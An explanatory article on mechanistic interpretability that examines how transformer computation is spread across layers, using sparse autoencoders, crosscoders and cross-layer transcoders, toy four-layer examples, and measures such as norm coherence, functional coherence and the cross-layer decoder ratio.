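# Measuring how much transformer computation is distributed across layers

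## What does it mean for a computation to be spread across layers?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, passes text through a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in the largest. Each layer adds something to what the earlier ones produced. Suppose a model works out that a sentence is about Denmark. One layer may do all the work while later layers carry the result forward. Several layers may each do part of it. Or the work may happen in steps, with one layer detecting that the sentence mentions Copenhagen and a later layer using that intermediate result to identify Denmark.

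Telling these possibilities apart is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings. Its explanations are often diagrams of steps, so a mistake about which layers did what means getting the number and order of steps wrong. For models of realistic size, researchers cannot determine the answer just by inspecting the weights, so they rely on indirect indicators that they compute from simplified descriptions of the model.

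### The residual stream and the features in it

The layers of a transformer pass information to each other through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors. At each token (a word or a piece of one), the stream starts as a vector that encodes the token. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it the outputs of its attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds to the stream a fixed vector scaled by the result.

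Leave attention aside, call the starting vector $x_0$, and write $m_\ell(x)$ for the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ when it reads $x$. After layer $\ell$ the stream is

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + m_\ell(x_{\ell-1}) = x_0 + m_1(x_0) + m_2(x_1) + \dots + m_\ell(x_{\ell-1}).$$

A direction that one layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer adds a component that cancels it, as Shi, Li and colleagues note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026).

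A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), such a representation is linear if the vectors of two features add when both are present and a more intense feature is the same vector scaled up. There is less agreement on what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tried defining a feature as a property that a large enough model would give its own neuron, but conceded that this helps little with features that have only been seen sharing neurons. We need some way to decide what counts as one feature before we can say that the same feature appears at several layers.

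A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. This causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others. Shi and colleagues give a very small example, in which two features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers both features, since $\text{ReLU}(h)$ gives $f_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ gives $f_2$. This fails only when both features are active together, which seldom happens if features are rare. Because of superposition, a single neuron in a large model can respond to several unrelated features, which makes neurons awkward units of explanation.

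### Four tools

To get around superposition, researchers train a second network, a dictionary, that re-expresses activations as a sum of a few vectors chosen from a long list. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. Its encoder weights determine how active it is on a given token, and its decoder vector is what it writes, in proportion to that activity. Training balances the error of the reconstruction against a penalty that keeps most latents silent. L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the average number of latents active on a token. A latent may or may not match a feature of the model. (Much of the literature calls latents "features" too, which hides this gap.)

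In the formulas below, $E$ stands for encoder weights, $D$ for decoder weights, and $b$ and $c$ for constants that training sets.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads the activations of one layer and reconstructs those same activations:

$$\hat{x}_\ell = D\,\text{ReLU}(E\,x_\ell + b) + c.$$

A crosscoder does this for several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It adds up encoder contributions from all the layers it covers, computes a single list of latent activations, and reconstructs each layer $\ell$ with a decoder specific to that layer:

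$$\hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k E_k\,x_k + b\Big) + c_\ell.$$

With only one layer in the sum, the formula reduces to that of an SAE. With more layers, each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for each layer, and these vectors may differ in length and direction. The formula describes the acausal crosscoder, the variant that *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies, in which the activation of a latent that helps reconstruct layer 1 may depend on layer 4. In causal variants, each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones.

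SAEs and acausal crosscoders describe what the stream contains. Transcoders instead imitate the computation that puts it there. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reads the input of one MLP and predicts its output, $y_\ell = m_\ell(x_{\ell-1})$:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = D\,\text{ReLU}(E\,x_{\ell-1} + b) + c.$$

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, each latent also reads the stream at one layer, but it helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones:

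$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D_{k\to\ell}\,\text{JumpReLU}(E_k\,x_{k-1}).$$

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The extra reach of a CLT requires more decoders. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders for a model of $L$ layers. For four layers, a CLT therefore has ten decoders, while a set of PLTs has four. A CLT latent that reads at layer 1 has four decoder vectors, while one that reads at layer 4 has one.

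### Why two layers can act like one wider layer

It may seem odd that several layers should compute one feature together, since they run one after another. Lindsey and colleagues argue that in a transformer it is fairly natural, and the argument rests on the stream being a plain sum. After two layers the stream is

$$x_2 = x_0 + m_1(x_0) + m_2\big(x_0 + m_1(x_0)\big).$$

The second MLP sees the starting vector and the output of the first MLP added together. Now suppose that the input weights of its neurons are perpendicular to whatever the first MLP wrote. The weighted sums that those neurons compute are then the same as if the first MLP had written nothing, and the expression reduces to

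$$x_2 = x_0 + m_1(x_0) + m_2(x_0).$$

A single MLP containing the neurons of both layers would write exactly this, so the order of the two layers no longer matters. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly describe two layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection through which the earlier layer can influence the later one. The reduction only needs to hold for the neurons in the second MLP that help compute the feature in question.

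The algebra is not exact for transformers, because they rescale the stream before each MLP. Anything the first layer writes therefore changes the scale of everything else in the second layer's input. This effect is often small, but it is not guaranteed to be.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training spreads computation across layers because models have spare depth. A feature that takes one step to compute could be computed in any of many layers, and nothing stops the model from splitting that step between them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first released in 2024, similarly argues that training exerts little pressure on which layer implements a feature, or on keeping the feature within one layer, so features may end up "smeared" over several. In a footnote, it questions whether it makes any difference to GPT-2 if a feature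 is in the 17th MLP or the 18th, and guesses that the problem starts in fairly small models and worsens with size.

These plausibility arguments show that layers can share a computation with no obvious disadvantage, but not how often they do. Layers can work in parallel only on information that was in the residual stream before the first of them ran. If computing a feature requires the result of another computation, the layer that supplies that result has to come first, and the feature then depends on the extra connection between the branches.

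### Four cases in a four-layer model

Several different arrangements can leave a feature visible at many layers. A four-layer toy model helps distinguish them. Only its MLPs matter, not attention or rescaling. In three cases, the model represents one feature, A, and the residual stream contains A at strength 1 after the last layer. In the fourth, it represents two features, B and C, each with its own direction.

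| Case | MLP 1 writes | MLP 2 writes | MLP 3 writes | MLP 4 writes | Stream after layers 1, 2, 3, 4 | What the writing layers read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1 of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | A: 1, 1, 1, 1 | Layer 1 reads the original input |
| Amplification | 0.25 of A | 0.25 of A | 0.25 of A | 0.25 of A | A: 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Layer 1 reads the original input; layers 2 to 4 read the A that earlier layers wrote |
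| Joint formation | 0.25 of A | 0.25 of A | 0.25 of A | 0.25 of A | A: 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Every layer reads only the original input |
| Multi-step computation | 1 of B | 0 | 1 of C | 0 | B: 1, 1, 1, 1; C: 0, 0, 1, 1 | Layer 1 reads the original input; layer 3 reads B |

In persistence, one layer does all the computation, but A is still in the stream after every later layer because the sum keeps it. Someone who checks only where A is present, and not which MLPs wrote it, could mistake this for a computation that involves the whole model.

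In amplification, one layer writes a weak version of A, and later layers detect it and add more. Under the simplest rule, layers 2 to 4 each write 0.25 if they find any A in the stream and otherwise write nothing. Ameisen and colleagues describe how this pattern appears in dictionaries, as many similar features activating each other in sequence. If one latent responds to Copenhagen and the next to Copenhagen as a seat of government, it is a matter of judgment whether the two are similar enough to count as amplification or the model has taken a step to a new feature.

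Joint formation is the parallel arrangement from the previous section. Each layer computes its quarter of A from the same original input, independently of the other quarters. In the table, joint formation and amplification have the same numbers for both the writes and the stream, and this is the central difficulty of the subject. The two differ in what would happen if layer 1 wrote nothing. Under joint formation, the other three layers would still produce 0.75 of A, but under amplification they would have nothing to amplify and the final strength would be zero. Even a complete record of what the layers wrote on this one input can't show which case it is.

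In multi-step computation, as in amplification, a later layer depends on an earlier one, but the later layer writes something different from what it reads. Here layer 3 reads B and writes C. If B stands for "the text mentions Copenhagen" and C for "the text concerns Denmark", an explanation that leaves out B omits a step of the reasoning. Merging the four writes of an amplification chain into one loses much less, because all four carry the same content, though it does lose the fact that the later writes depend on the first.

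Real models probably mix these cases. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical example in which two features are already in the residual stream, the MLPs of two successive layers combine them into a third, and all three then persist. With a separate dictionary at each layer, these three features appear as thirteen.

The literature often discusses joint formation under the name cross-layer superposition, but a model could form a single feature jointly using neurons that do nothing else. In cross-layer superposition, the layers also share their neurons among many such features, so no layer's contribution makes sense by itself. Suppose MLP 1 writes 0.5 of A when A is present and, through interference, 0.25 of A when some unrelated feature is present. MLP 2 writes 0.5 of A in the first case and −0.25 in the second. Each MLP's output alone mixes the two features, but their sum is correct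 in both cases, equal to 1 when A is present and 0 when it is not. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tries to avoid this problem by fitting its SAE to the residual stream, which sums the contributions of all earlier layers. This misses any parts of a feature that later layers write.

The meaning of "cross-layer superposition" also varies. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses the term to mean that a few sparse features, active at the same time at several layers, encode one concept. Read literally, that definition would also include persistence if the dictionary at each layer had learned its own copy of A.

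### No agreed measure and no known ceiling

There is no single agreed definition of how distributed a computation is, and one is hard to choose because reasonable measures give different answers, as the four-layer model shows. If we count the MLPs that write A, the answer is one for persistence and four for joint formation. If we count the layers at which the stream contains A, it is four for both. If we count the steps that have to happen in order, it is two for amplification, because layer 1 writes some A and the later layers respond to it, but one for joint formation, even though the writes are identical in both cases.

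Published measures differ in the same way. *fmxcoders* (2026) proposes two for crosscoder latents. Norm coherence is the sum of a latent's decoder norms over the layers divided by the largest of them, so it depends on where the latent writes. Functional coherence is the same kind of ratio, but uses how much the latent's activation changes when the input from each layer is removed. For CLTs, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the fraction of a latent's decoder norm that goes to layers after the one it reads.

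Theory does not provide a measure either. For a single layer, there are firm lower bounds on how much features in superposition must overlap. If $d$ features have unit-length directions in a space of $m$ dimensions, with $d$ larger than $m$, then the squared overlaps between them, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least $d(d-m)/m$. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, meet this bound exactly, because each of the six ordered pairs has a squared overlap of 1/4, for a total of 1.5. Extending such a result to features that span layers would require knowing what replaces $m$. Shi and colleagues looked for a published capacity bound for the cross-layer case and found none.

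Adding up the widths of the layers does not give a proper bound, because the layers' contents overlap. The stream after layer 4 contains everything that was in the stream after layer 1, apart from what later layers cancelled, and a copy of a vector adds no information. Shi and colleagues argue that a proper bound would have to account for such dependencies. It would also have to specify the reader, since an analyst who can inspect all the layers at once has access to more information than layer 4, which receives only the state that the earlier layers passed along. If the features that seem to span layers turn out to be produced in one layer and then amplified in later ones, the single-layer bounds may already describe the relevant bottlenecks.

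*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) presents an informal argument about what would let a model represent as much as another with twice as many neurons. If the number of features grew only in proportion to the number of neurons, the smaller model would represent less. Cross-layer superposition could make up the difference only if the number of features it holds grows more than proportionally. The argument does not establish that any arrangement of layers can meet this requirement.

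There is no theoretical maximum, so researchers have to compare measured values with baselines and with one another. They rely mainly on four indicators. The distribution of decoder norms gives the length of the vector a latent writes at each layer. The gain from joint fitting compares one dictionary for all layers with a separate dictionary for each, on sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. Duplicate counts give the number of latents found at different layers that appear to represent the same feature. Path length is the number of links between the input and the output in an attribution graph, which maps how tokens and active latents linearly affect one another and the model's prediction on one prompt.

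## What do decoder norms show about which layers carry a feature?

The simplest way to compare what a crosscoder latent writes at different layers is to compare the lengths of its decoder vectors. Latent $i$ writes the vector $d_{i,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and its decoder norm at that layer is the length $N_{i,\ell} = \lVert d_{i,\ell} \rVert$. The list of these norms over all layers is the latent's decoder-norm profile. Only the shape of the profile matters, because doubling all of a latent's decoder vectors and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore often rescale each profile in plots so that its largest value is 1.

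Norm coherence, the measure from *fmxcoders*, reduces a profile to one number:

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} N_{i,\ell}}{\max_{\ell} N_{i,\ell}}.$$

This measure equals 1 if the latent writes at a single layer and $L$ if it writes equally strongly at all $L$ layers. It doesn't depend on which layers these are, so decoder norms of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) both give 2.

Training fits the decoder vectors to reconstruct each layer's activations as closely as possible, similar to how a regression fits coefficients. A large norm at layer 3 means that the latent's activation predicts much of what the dictionary has to reconstruct there, whether or not layer 3 computed any of it.

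### Two places to measure, two opposite rankings

In the four-layer model, the decoder norms depend on what the dictionary reconstructs. Suppose an ideal dictionary has exactly one latent per feature, with activation 1 whenever the feature is present. The latent's decoder norm at each layer equals the feature's strength in the stream after that layer if the dictionary reconstructs the residual stream, or the strength that the layer's MLP writes if it reconstructs MLP outputs.

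| Case | Norms for the residual stream | Coherence | Norms for MLP outputs | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Amplification | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |
| Joint formation | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |
| Multi-step, feature B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Multi-step, feature C | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

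In the residual stream, the feature that a single layer computed gets the highest possible norm coherence, and the features that four layers built together get a lower one. For MLP outputs, the ranking reverses. A norm coherence of 4 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether the dictionary was trained on the residual stream or on MLP outputs. MLP outputs are the better choice for finding which layers write a feature.

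Neither site separates amplification from joint formation, because the layers write the same things in both cases.

### Profiles in an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and plotted the decoder norms across layers for 50 randomly sampled latents, which they describe as representative. Most latents' norms peak at one layer and decay on both sides. Some decay suddenly, which indicates a localized feature. More often the decay is gradual, and many latents have substantial norms at most or even all layers.

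The gradual rise looks like the amplification and joint formation rows of the table, and it is just as ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues say it is consistent with cross-layer superposition but could also come from one layer producing a feature and the next amplifying it. They think telling these apart would take more research, ideally an analysis of the circuits involved.

The fall after the peak also needs explaining, since nothing falls in the four-layer model. Later layers may be erasing the feature, but part of the fall could come from how the data was prepared. Before training, Lindsey and colleagues normalized each layer's activations separately so that every layer would contribute comparably to the loss. Otherwise, the layers with the largest activations would dominate the reconstruction error. In many models, those are the late layers. Heimersheim and Turner found that the norm of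 the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, and Ameisen and colleagues observed the same growth in their own 18-layer research model.

When normalization divides by a number that grows with depth, a constant feature's decoder norm shrinks from layer to layer. In an exaggerated case where the four-layer model's stream doubles in length at every layer, normalization divides by 1, 2, 4 and 8. Persistence then gives norms of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, with a coherence of 1.875. Amplification and joint formation give 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.125, with a coherence of 3.25. This reverses the ranking again, this time without a change in where we measure.

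The normalized numbers are arguably more relevant, because the model also rescales the stream before each MLP reads it. Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that the stream's growth lets a layer drown out old information by writing new information at a larger magnitude, instead of erasing the old. Ameisen and colleagues infer that a model has to actively amplify a feature at many layers to keep it legible. A feature that persists passively has a flat profile in raw activations. In normalized activations from a model whose stream grows, a feature's profile stays flat only if something keeps adding to the feature.

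Lindsey and colleagues also used norm profiles to compare three models of increasing size. They trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each model, which gave every latent 30 norms. They then used nonnegative matrix factorization to approximate each latent's norms as a sum of a few common patterns. In a run with four patterns, one roughly covered the early layers of all three models and another the late layers. The third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth the middle layers of the two larger ones. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a hint that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow, though they call the analysis very preliminary. The factorization also suggests that latents tend to occupy bands of neighboring layers, which fits the single peaks in the 50 sampled profiles.

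### When the norm holds steady but the direction turns

A feature's decoder vectors at two layers can have the same norm but point in different directions. Passive persistence can't produce this, because the residual stream carries a vector forward unchanged. So when a feature's decoder norms are flat across layers, comparing the vectors' directions tests whether the feature is only persisting passively.

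Crosscoders can make this check because each latent represents whatever activates on the same inputs at different layers, even if its direction changes. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Yun and colleagues, which fitted a single dictionary to all layers and in effect treated a feature as the same only where its direction was the same.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the directions of each latent's decoder vectors between layers, and chose three latents to illustrate the range of behavior. The first latent's direction drifted over about the same number of layers as its norm took to decay. The second kept a fairly stable direction wherever it had an appreciable norm. The third persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. A random sample of 36 latents led to a similar conclusion. Most directions are much more stable than chance would predict,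 but they still drift substantially, even across layers where the norm remains strong. They conclude that the model does not simply relay these features passively through the stream.

A flat profile of decoder norms can hide a large change to a feature's direction. Suppose a feature is represented by the vector (1, 0) after layer 1 and (0, 1) after layer 2. Both norms are 1, so the profile is flat. But layer 2 must add (−1, 1) to remove the old vector and write the new one. That vector has a length of about 1.41, so layer 2 has written more than layer 1 did.

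Drift can also mean that the latent covers more than one feature. In the multi-step case, suppose C never occurs without B. A crosscoder can then describe both features with one latent, whose decoder vector is B at layers 1 and 2 and the sum of B and C at layers 3 and 4. Its norms are 1, 1, 1.41 and 1.41, its direction turns by 45 degrees at layer 3, and its coherence is 3.4 out of 4. From the norms alone, a reader would infer one long-lived feature that gets a little stronger, but the direction turns because the model computed a new feature, C. Drift is therefore evidence against passive persistence, but it doesn't show whether the model moved the same feature to a new direction or computed a different one.

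### Before and after a single MLP

A narrower experiment avoids some of these problems by looking at only one MLP. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder whose latents read the residual stream just before an MLP, and whose decoders reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. They compared each latent's two decoder norms and found three clear groups. Some latents help reconstruct almost only the stream before the MLP, so they represent information that this MLP does not write. Others help reconstruct almost only the MLP's output, and Lindsey and colleagues call these newly computed features. The rest help reconstruct both.

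This comparison isolates persistence better than a residual-stream profile does. At layer 2 of the four-layer model, a persistent feature has a strength of 1 before the MLP and 0 in the MLP's output, which puts it in the first group. In amplification and joint formation, both strengths are 0.25, which puts the feature in the group that writes to both. In the multi-step case, layer 3 has B before the MLP and C in the MLP's output. The comparison still doesn't distinguish amplification from joint formation, because it shows that the MLP adds more of a feature that was already present, but not whether the feature's presence caused the MLP to add more.

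The newly computed features often seem to be generalizations, though Lindsey and colleagues describe this pattern as anecdotal. They give the example of a latent that activates on words expressing uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs are latents that each respond to one such word in particular contexts.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the directions that latents write before the MLP and in its output, using latents with 30 to 70 percent of their total norm in the output. The two directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was low and varied widely. If the MLP only amplified these features, the directions would be identical. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs relay many features without any nonlinear change but along a different axis, which would explain the drift across the full 18 layers.

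### The price of writing to another layer

Profiles also depend on the loss that trains the dictionary. To keep latents sparse, the loss often charges each one for its activation multiplied by the size of its decoder. With a decoder vector at every layer, there are two natural ways to define that size. One adds up the norms of the separate vectors. The other joins the vectors end to end and takes the norm of the resulting long vector:

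$$\text{summed: } \sum_{\ell} N_{i,\ell} \qquad\qquad \text{joined: } \sqrt{\sum_{\ell} N_{i,\ell}^2}$$

If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, its summed size is $N$ and its joined size is $\sqrt{N}$. A latent that writes to 16 layers therefore has a penalty of 16 under the summed rule and 4 under the joined rule. Sixteen separate latents that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 16 under both rules. The summed rule thus penalizes one broad latent as much as many narrow ones, while under the joined rule the broad latent has a smaller penalty, and its advantage grows with the number of layers it writes to.

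Lindsey and colleagues used the summed rule in all their crosscoder experiments. It allows a fair comparison with the total loss of separate SAEs, and it is better at revealing layer-specific features. They note that the joined rule gives a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues use the joined rule and further reduce the added penalty for writing to more layers, by passing the product of activation and joined norm through tanh, which levels off at 1. If a latent that writes to one layer has a product of 1 (after scaling), its penalty is tanh(1), or 0.76. Writing equally strongly to four layers doubles the product but raises the penalty only to tanh(2), or 0.96.

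The two rules also distort a profile differently, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a feature is either absent or present at full strength, with strength $t_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and one latent represents it with activation 1. Training minimizes the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the decoder size. The best norms are

$$\text{summed: } N_\ell = \max\!\left(t_\ell - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right) \qquad\qquad \text{joined: } N_\ell = t_\ell\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2T}\right), \quad T = \sqrt{\sum_\ell t_\ell^2},$$

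with the joined norms all zero if $T$ is less than $\lambda/2$. The summed rule subtracts the same amount at every layer and so cuts off the weak end of a profile. The joined rule shrinks all the norms by the same factor and preserves the shape.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the summed rule changes the residual-stream profile for amplification from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75. The feature then seems to start at layer 2, and its coherence drops from 2.5 to 2. For MLP outputs, the summed rule shrinks all four writes of 0.25 to zero, so the latent disappears, whereas the joined rule leaves four writes of 0.125. A persistent feature has a single write of 1, which either rule shrinks only to 0.75. In this setting, the summed rule is therefore worst at detecting features that many layers build in small pieces.

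Crosscoders that compare two models at one layer each provide evidence that penalties distort profiles in practice. Their loss is the same, with models in place of layers. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that the summed rule produces latents that write to only one model and that the joined rule does not. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and traces some of these exclusive latents to the training loss, which can make a concept look unique to the chat model when it exists in both. The equivalent mistake with layers would be to conclude that a feature is absent from a layer where it is only weak.

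The summed rule can also favor shared latents. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, a latent shared between two models incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the dictionary has too few latents, training prioritizes shared ones, and exclusive latents must activate more often to be kept. In the paper's experiments, exclusive latents activated about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. If latents compete in the same way across layers, some with narrow profiles may be mixtures rather than single, local features.

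Changing the rule may not affect a CLT much. Jakob Hansen tried the summed rule while training CLTs for the Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how L0 was distributed over the layers, but the decoder norms varied more widely. The trial was brief and informal, and L0 by layer measures where latents read, not where they write.

Some dictionaries are trained without a penalty on decoder norms. The crosscoders in *fmxcoders*, for example, enforce sparsity by keeping only the strongest activations, 64 per token. On eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, their norm coherence averages more than 7 out of a possible 8, but their functional coherence, which measures how many layers a latent's activation depends on, is only about 2.

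A score above 7 is weak evidence that features are spread across layers, because an untrained crosscoder would get about the same score. The standard crosscoder starts training with independent random decoder weights of equal variance at every layer. In a model like Pythia-410M, with 1,024 dimensions, eight such random vectors have almost the same length, and their norm coherence is about 7.8. Training changes the weights, but without a penalty on norms it puts little pressure on them to become uneven. Lindsey and colleagues found clear peaks under the summed rule, but they also covered all 18 layers of a different model, so the contrast can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

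### How much a cross-layer transcoder writes to later layers

A CLT avoids one of the ambiguities in the residual-stream results because it reconstructs MLP outputs, and a feature that merely persists in the residual stream doesn't appear in the outputs of later MLPs. In Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs for the 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, some latents contribute mainly to one or a few layers, others have strong outputs all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between. Taken at face value, these results show that for many features, several MLPs write something that one early activation can predict.

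Decoder norms are risky to take at face value because the sparsity penalty favors latents that write to many layers. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that extra decoder vectors add so little to this penalty that an early latent may predict a later MLP's output directly and skip the steps in between. In the multi-step case, such a latent would write B at layer 1 and C at layer 3. Its norms would be 1, 0, 1, 0, the same as if two layers had worked on one feature.

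*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* puts a number on how far CLT latents spread. For a latent that reads at layer $r$, the cross-layer decoder ratio is

$$\text{CLDR} = \frac{\sum_{\ell > r} N_\ell^2}{\sum_{\ell \ge r} N_\ell^2},$$

the share of its squared decoder norm that goes to layers after the one it reads. A latent that writes only at its own layer has a ratio of 0. For a latent that reads at layer 1 of the four-layer model, persistence gives 0, while amplification and joint formation both give 0.75.

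The study computed this ratio for latents that read at four depths in each of two openly available CLTs, one for the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B and one for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. It plotted the ratio against how closely each latent's encoder matches the input direction of a single neuron in the original MLP. At every depth, latents that match a neuron more closely tend to have lower ratios, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Latents that match no neuron generally have ratios above 0.8. In the late layers, a distinct group of neuron-aligned latents has ratios around 0.5.

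A ratio above 0.8 seems to indicate heavy use of later layers, but the number needs a baseline. If a latent can write to $n$ layers, counting its own, and spreads its norm evenly over them, its ratio is $(n-1)/n$. The baseline therefore depends on where the latent reads. Counting layers from 0, as the study does, gives these values:

| Model | Layer read | Layers it can write to | Ratio for an even spread |
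|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 26 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 14 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 16 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |

A ratio of 0.8 therefore has opposite meanings at the two ends of the table. At layer 0 of Gemma, the latent's own layer receives 20 percent of the squared norm, about five times an even share. At layer 12 of Llama, 20 percent is less than the even share of 25 percent, so the latent writes disproportionately to later layers. Part of any decline in the ratio with depth occurs because deeper latents have fewer layers left to write to.

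Even this baseline assumes that the MLP outputs are equally large at every layer. The formula doesn't correct for scale, so if later outputs are larger, a latent that explains the same fraction of each output will have larger norms at later layers. If the outputs doubled in size at each layer, a latent with four layers available would score 0.99 instead of 0.75. A fair baseline would have to use the actual size of each layer's output, or the scale on which the CLT was trained.

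Squaring the norms also affects the ratio. If a latent at layer 18 of Gemma has a ratio of 0.5 and writes equally to the seven later layers, each of those vectors is 0.38 times as long as the one at its own layer. Its norm coherence is 3.6 out of 8, which is well below an even spread but still far from local. A neuron in the original model writes only to the output of its own MLP, so a latent that copied one exactly would have a ratio of 0. The neuron-aligned group must therefore also predict part of the outputs of later MLPs.

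The gap between the two groups is harder to dismiss than the individual values, because latents that read at the same layer share a baseline. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* interprets the gap as a sign that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original model's computation, but calls this part of its work preliminary. The ratio alone can't establish that interpretation, because a feature that several layers really did build together would probably not match any single neuron, and it would have a high ratio too.

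## Does a feature with evenly spread decoder norms draw on many layers?

Decoder norms describe only where a crosscoder latent writes. Its encoder weights determine which layers it reads, and these need not be the layers it writes to. A latent could detect a feature from layer 3 alone and still write to all eight of the crosscoder's layers. *fmxcoders* (Demou et al., ICML 2026) tests for this mismatch. The gap between its two coherence scores, above 7 and about 2 out of 8, suggests that the mismatch is common in standard crosscoders.

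### Removing one layer at a time

To compute functional coherence, take a token with activations $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$ at the $L$ layers, and let $z_i(x)$ be the activation of latent $i$. Now replace $x_\ell$ with zeros, leave the other layers as they are, and run the encoder again on this altered input, $M_\ell(x)$. The latent's dependence on layer $\ell$ is the relative change in its activation, averaged over many tokens:

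$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(M_\ell(x))}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\right].$$

Functional coherence is the sum of these changes divided by the largest of them:

$$c_i^{f} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^\ell}{\max_{\ell} S_i^\ell}.$$

Like norm coherence, this score runs from 1 to $L$. If zeroing layer 1 cuts a latent's activation by 80 percent and zeroing each of layers 2 to 4 cuts it by 10 percent, the score is 1.1/0.8, or about 1.4.

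The constant $\epsilon$, set to $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero, but the formula is only informative on tokens where the latent is active. If zeroing a layer activated an inactive latent, the ratio would be about a hundred million and would dominate the average.

Demou and colleagues computed the score on 10 million held-out tokens, with one extra pass through the crosscoder for each layer. The language model does not run again, so when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer 3, layer 4 keeps its original activations.

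### Even writing, narrow reading

The experiments cover four small language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries are either standard crosscoders or a modified version called the factorized masked crosscoder, or fmxcoder. Each dictionary has 16,384 latents and reads and reconstructs the residual stream after each of eight consecutive middle layers.

On Pythia-410M, every version has a similarly high norm coherence, but functional coherence roughly doubles in the fmxcoder with masking. Individual latents show how little one score reveals about the other. These six come from a masked fmxcoder trained on Gemma 2 2B:

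| What the latent responds to | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of advocacy ("lobbying", "pleaded") | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| US states and cities | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Supernatural beings and powers | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Short word fragments | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Closing brackets | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Among the ten latents that the paper lists, norm coherence stays between 5.5 and 7.4, while functional coherence ranges from 1.0 to 7.1. Someone with only the decoder norms could not have told the digit detector from the detector of advocacy verbs. The ten latents were chosen from the two extremes of functional coherence, so they don't show how common either kind is.

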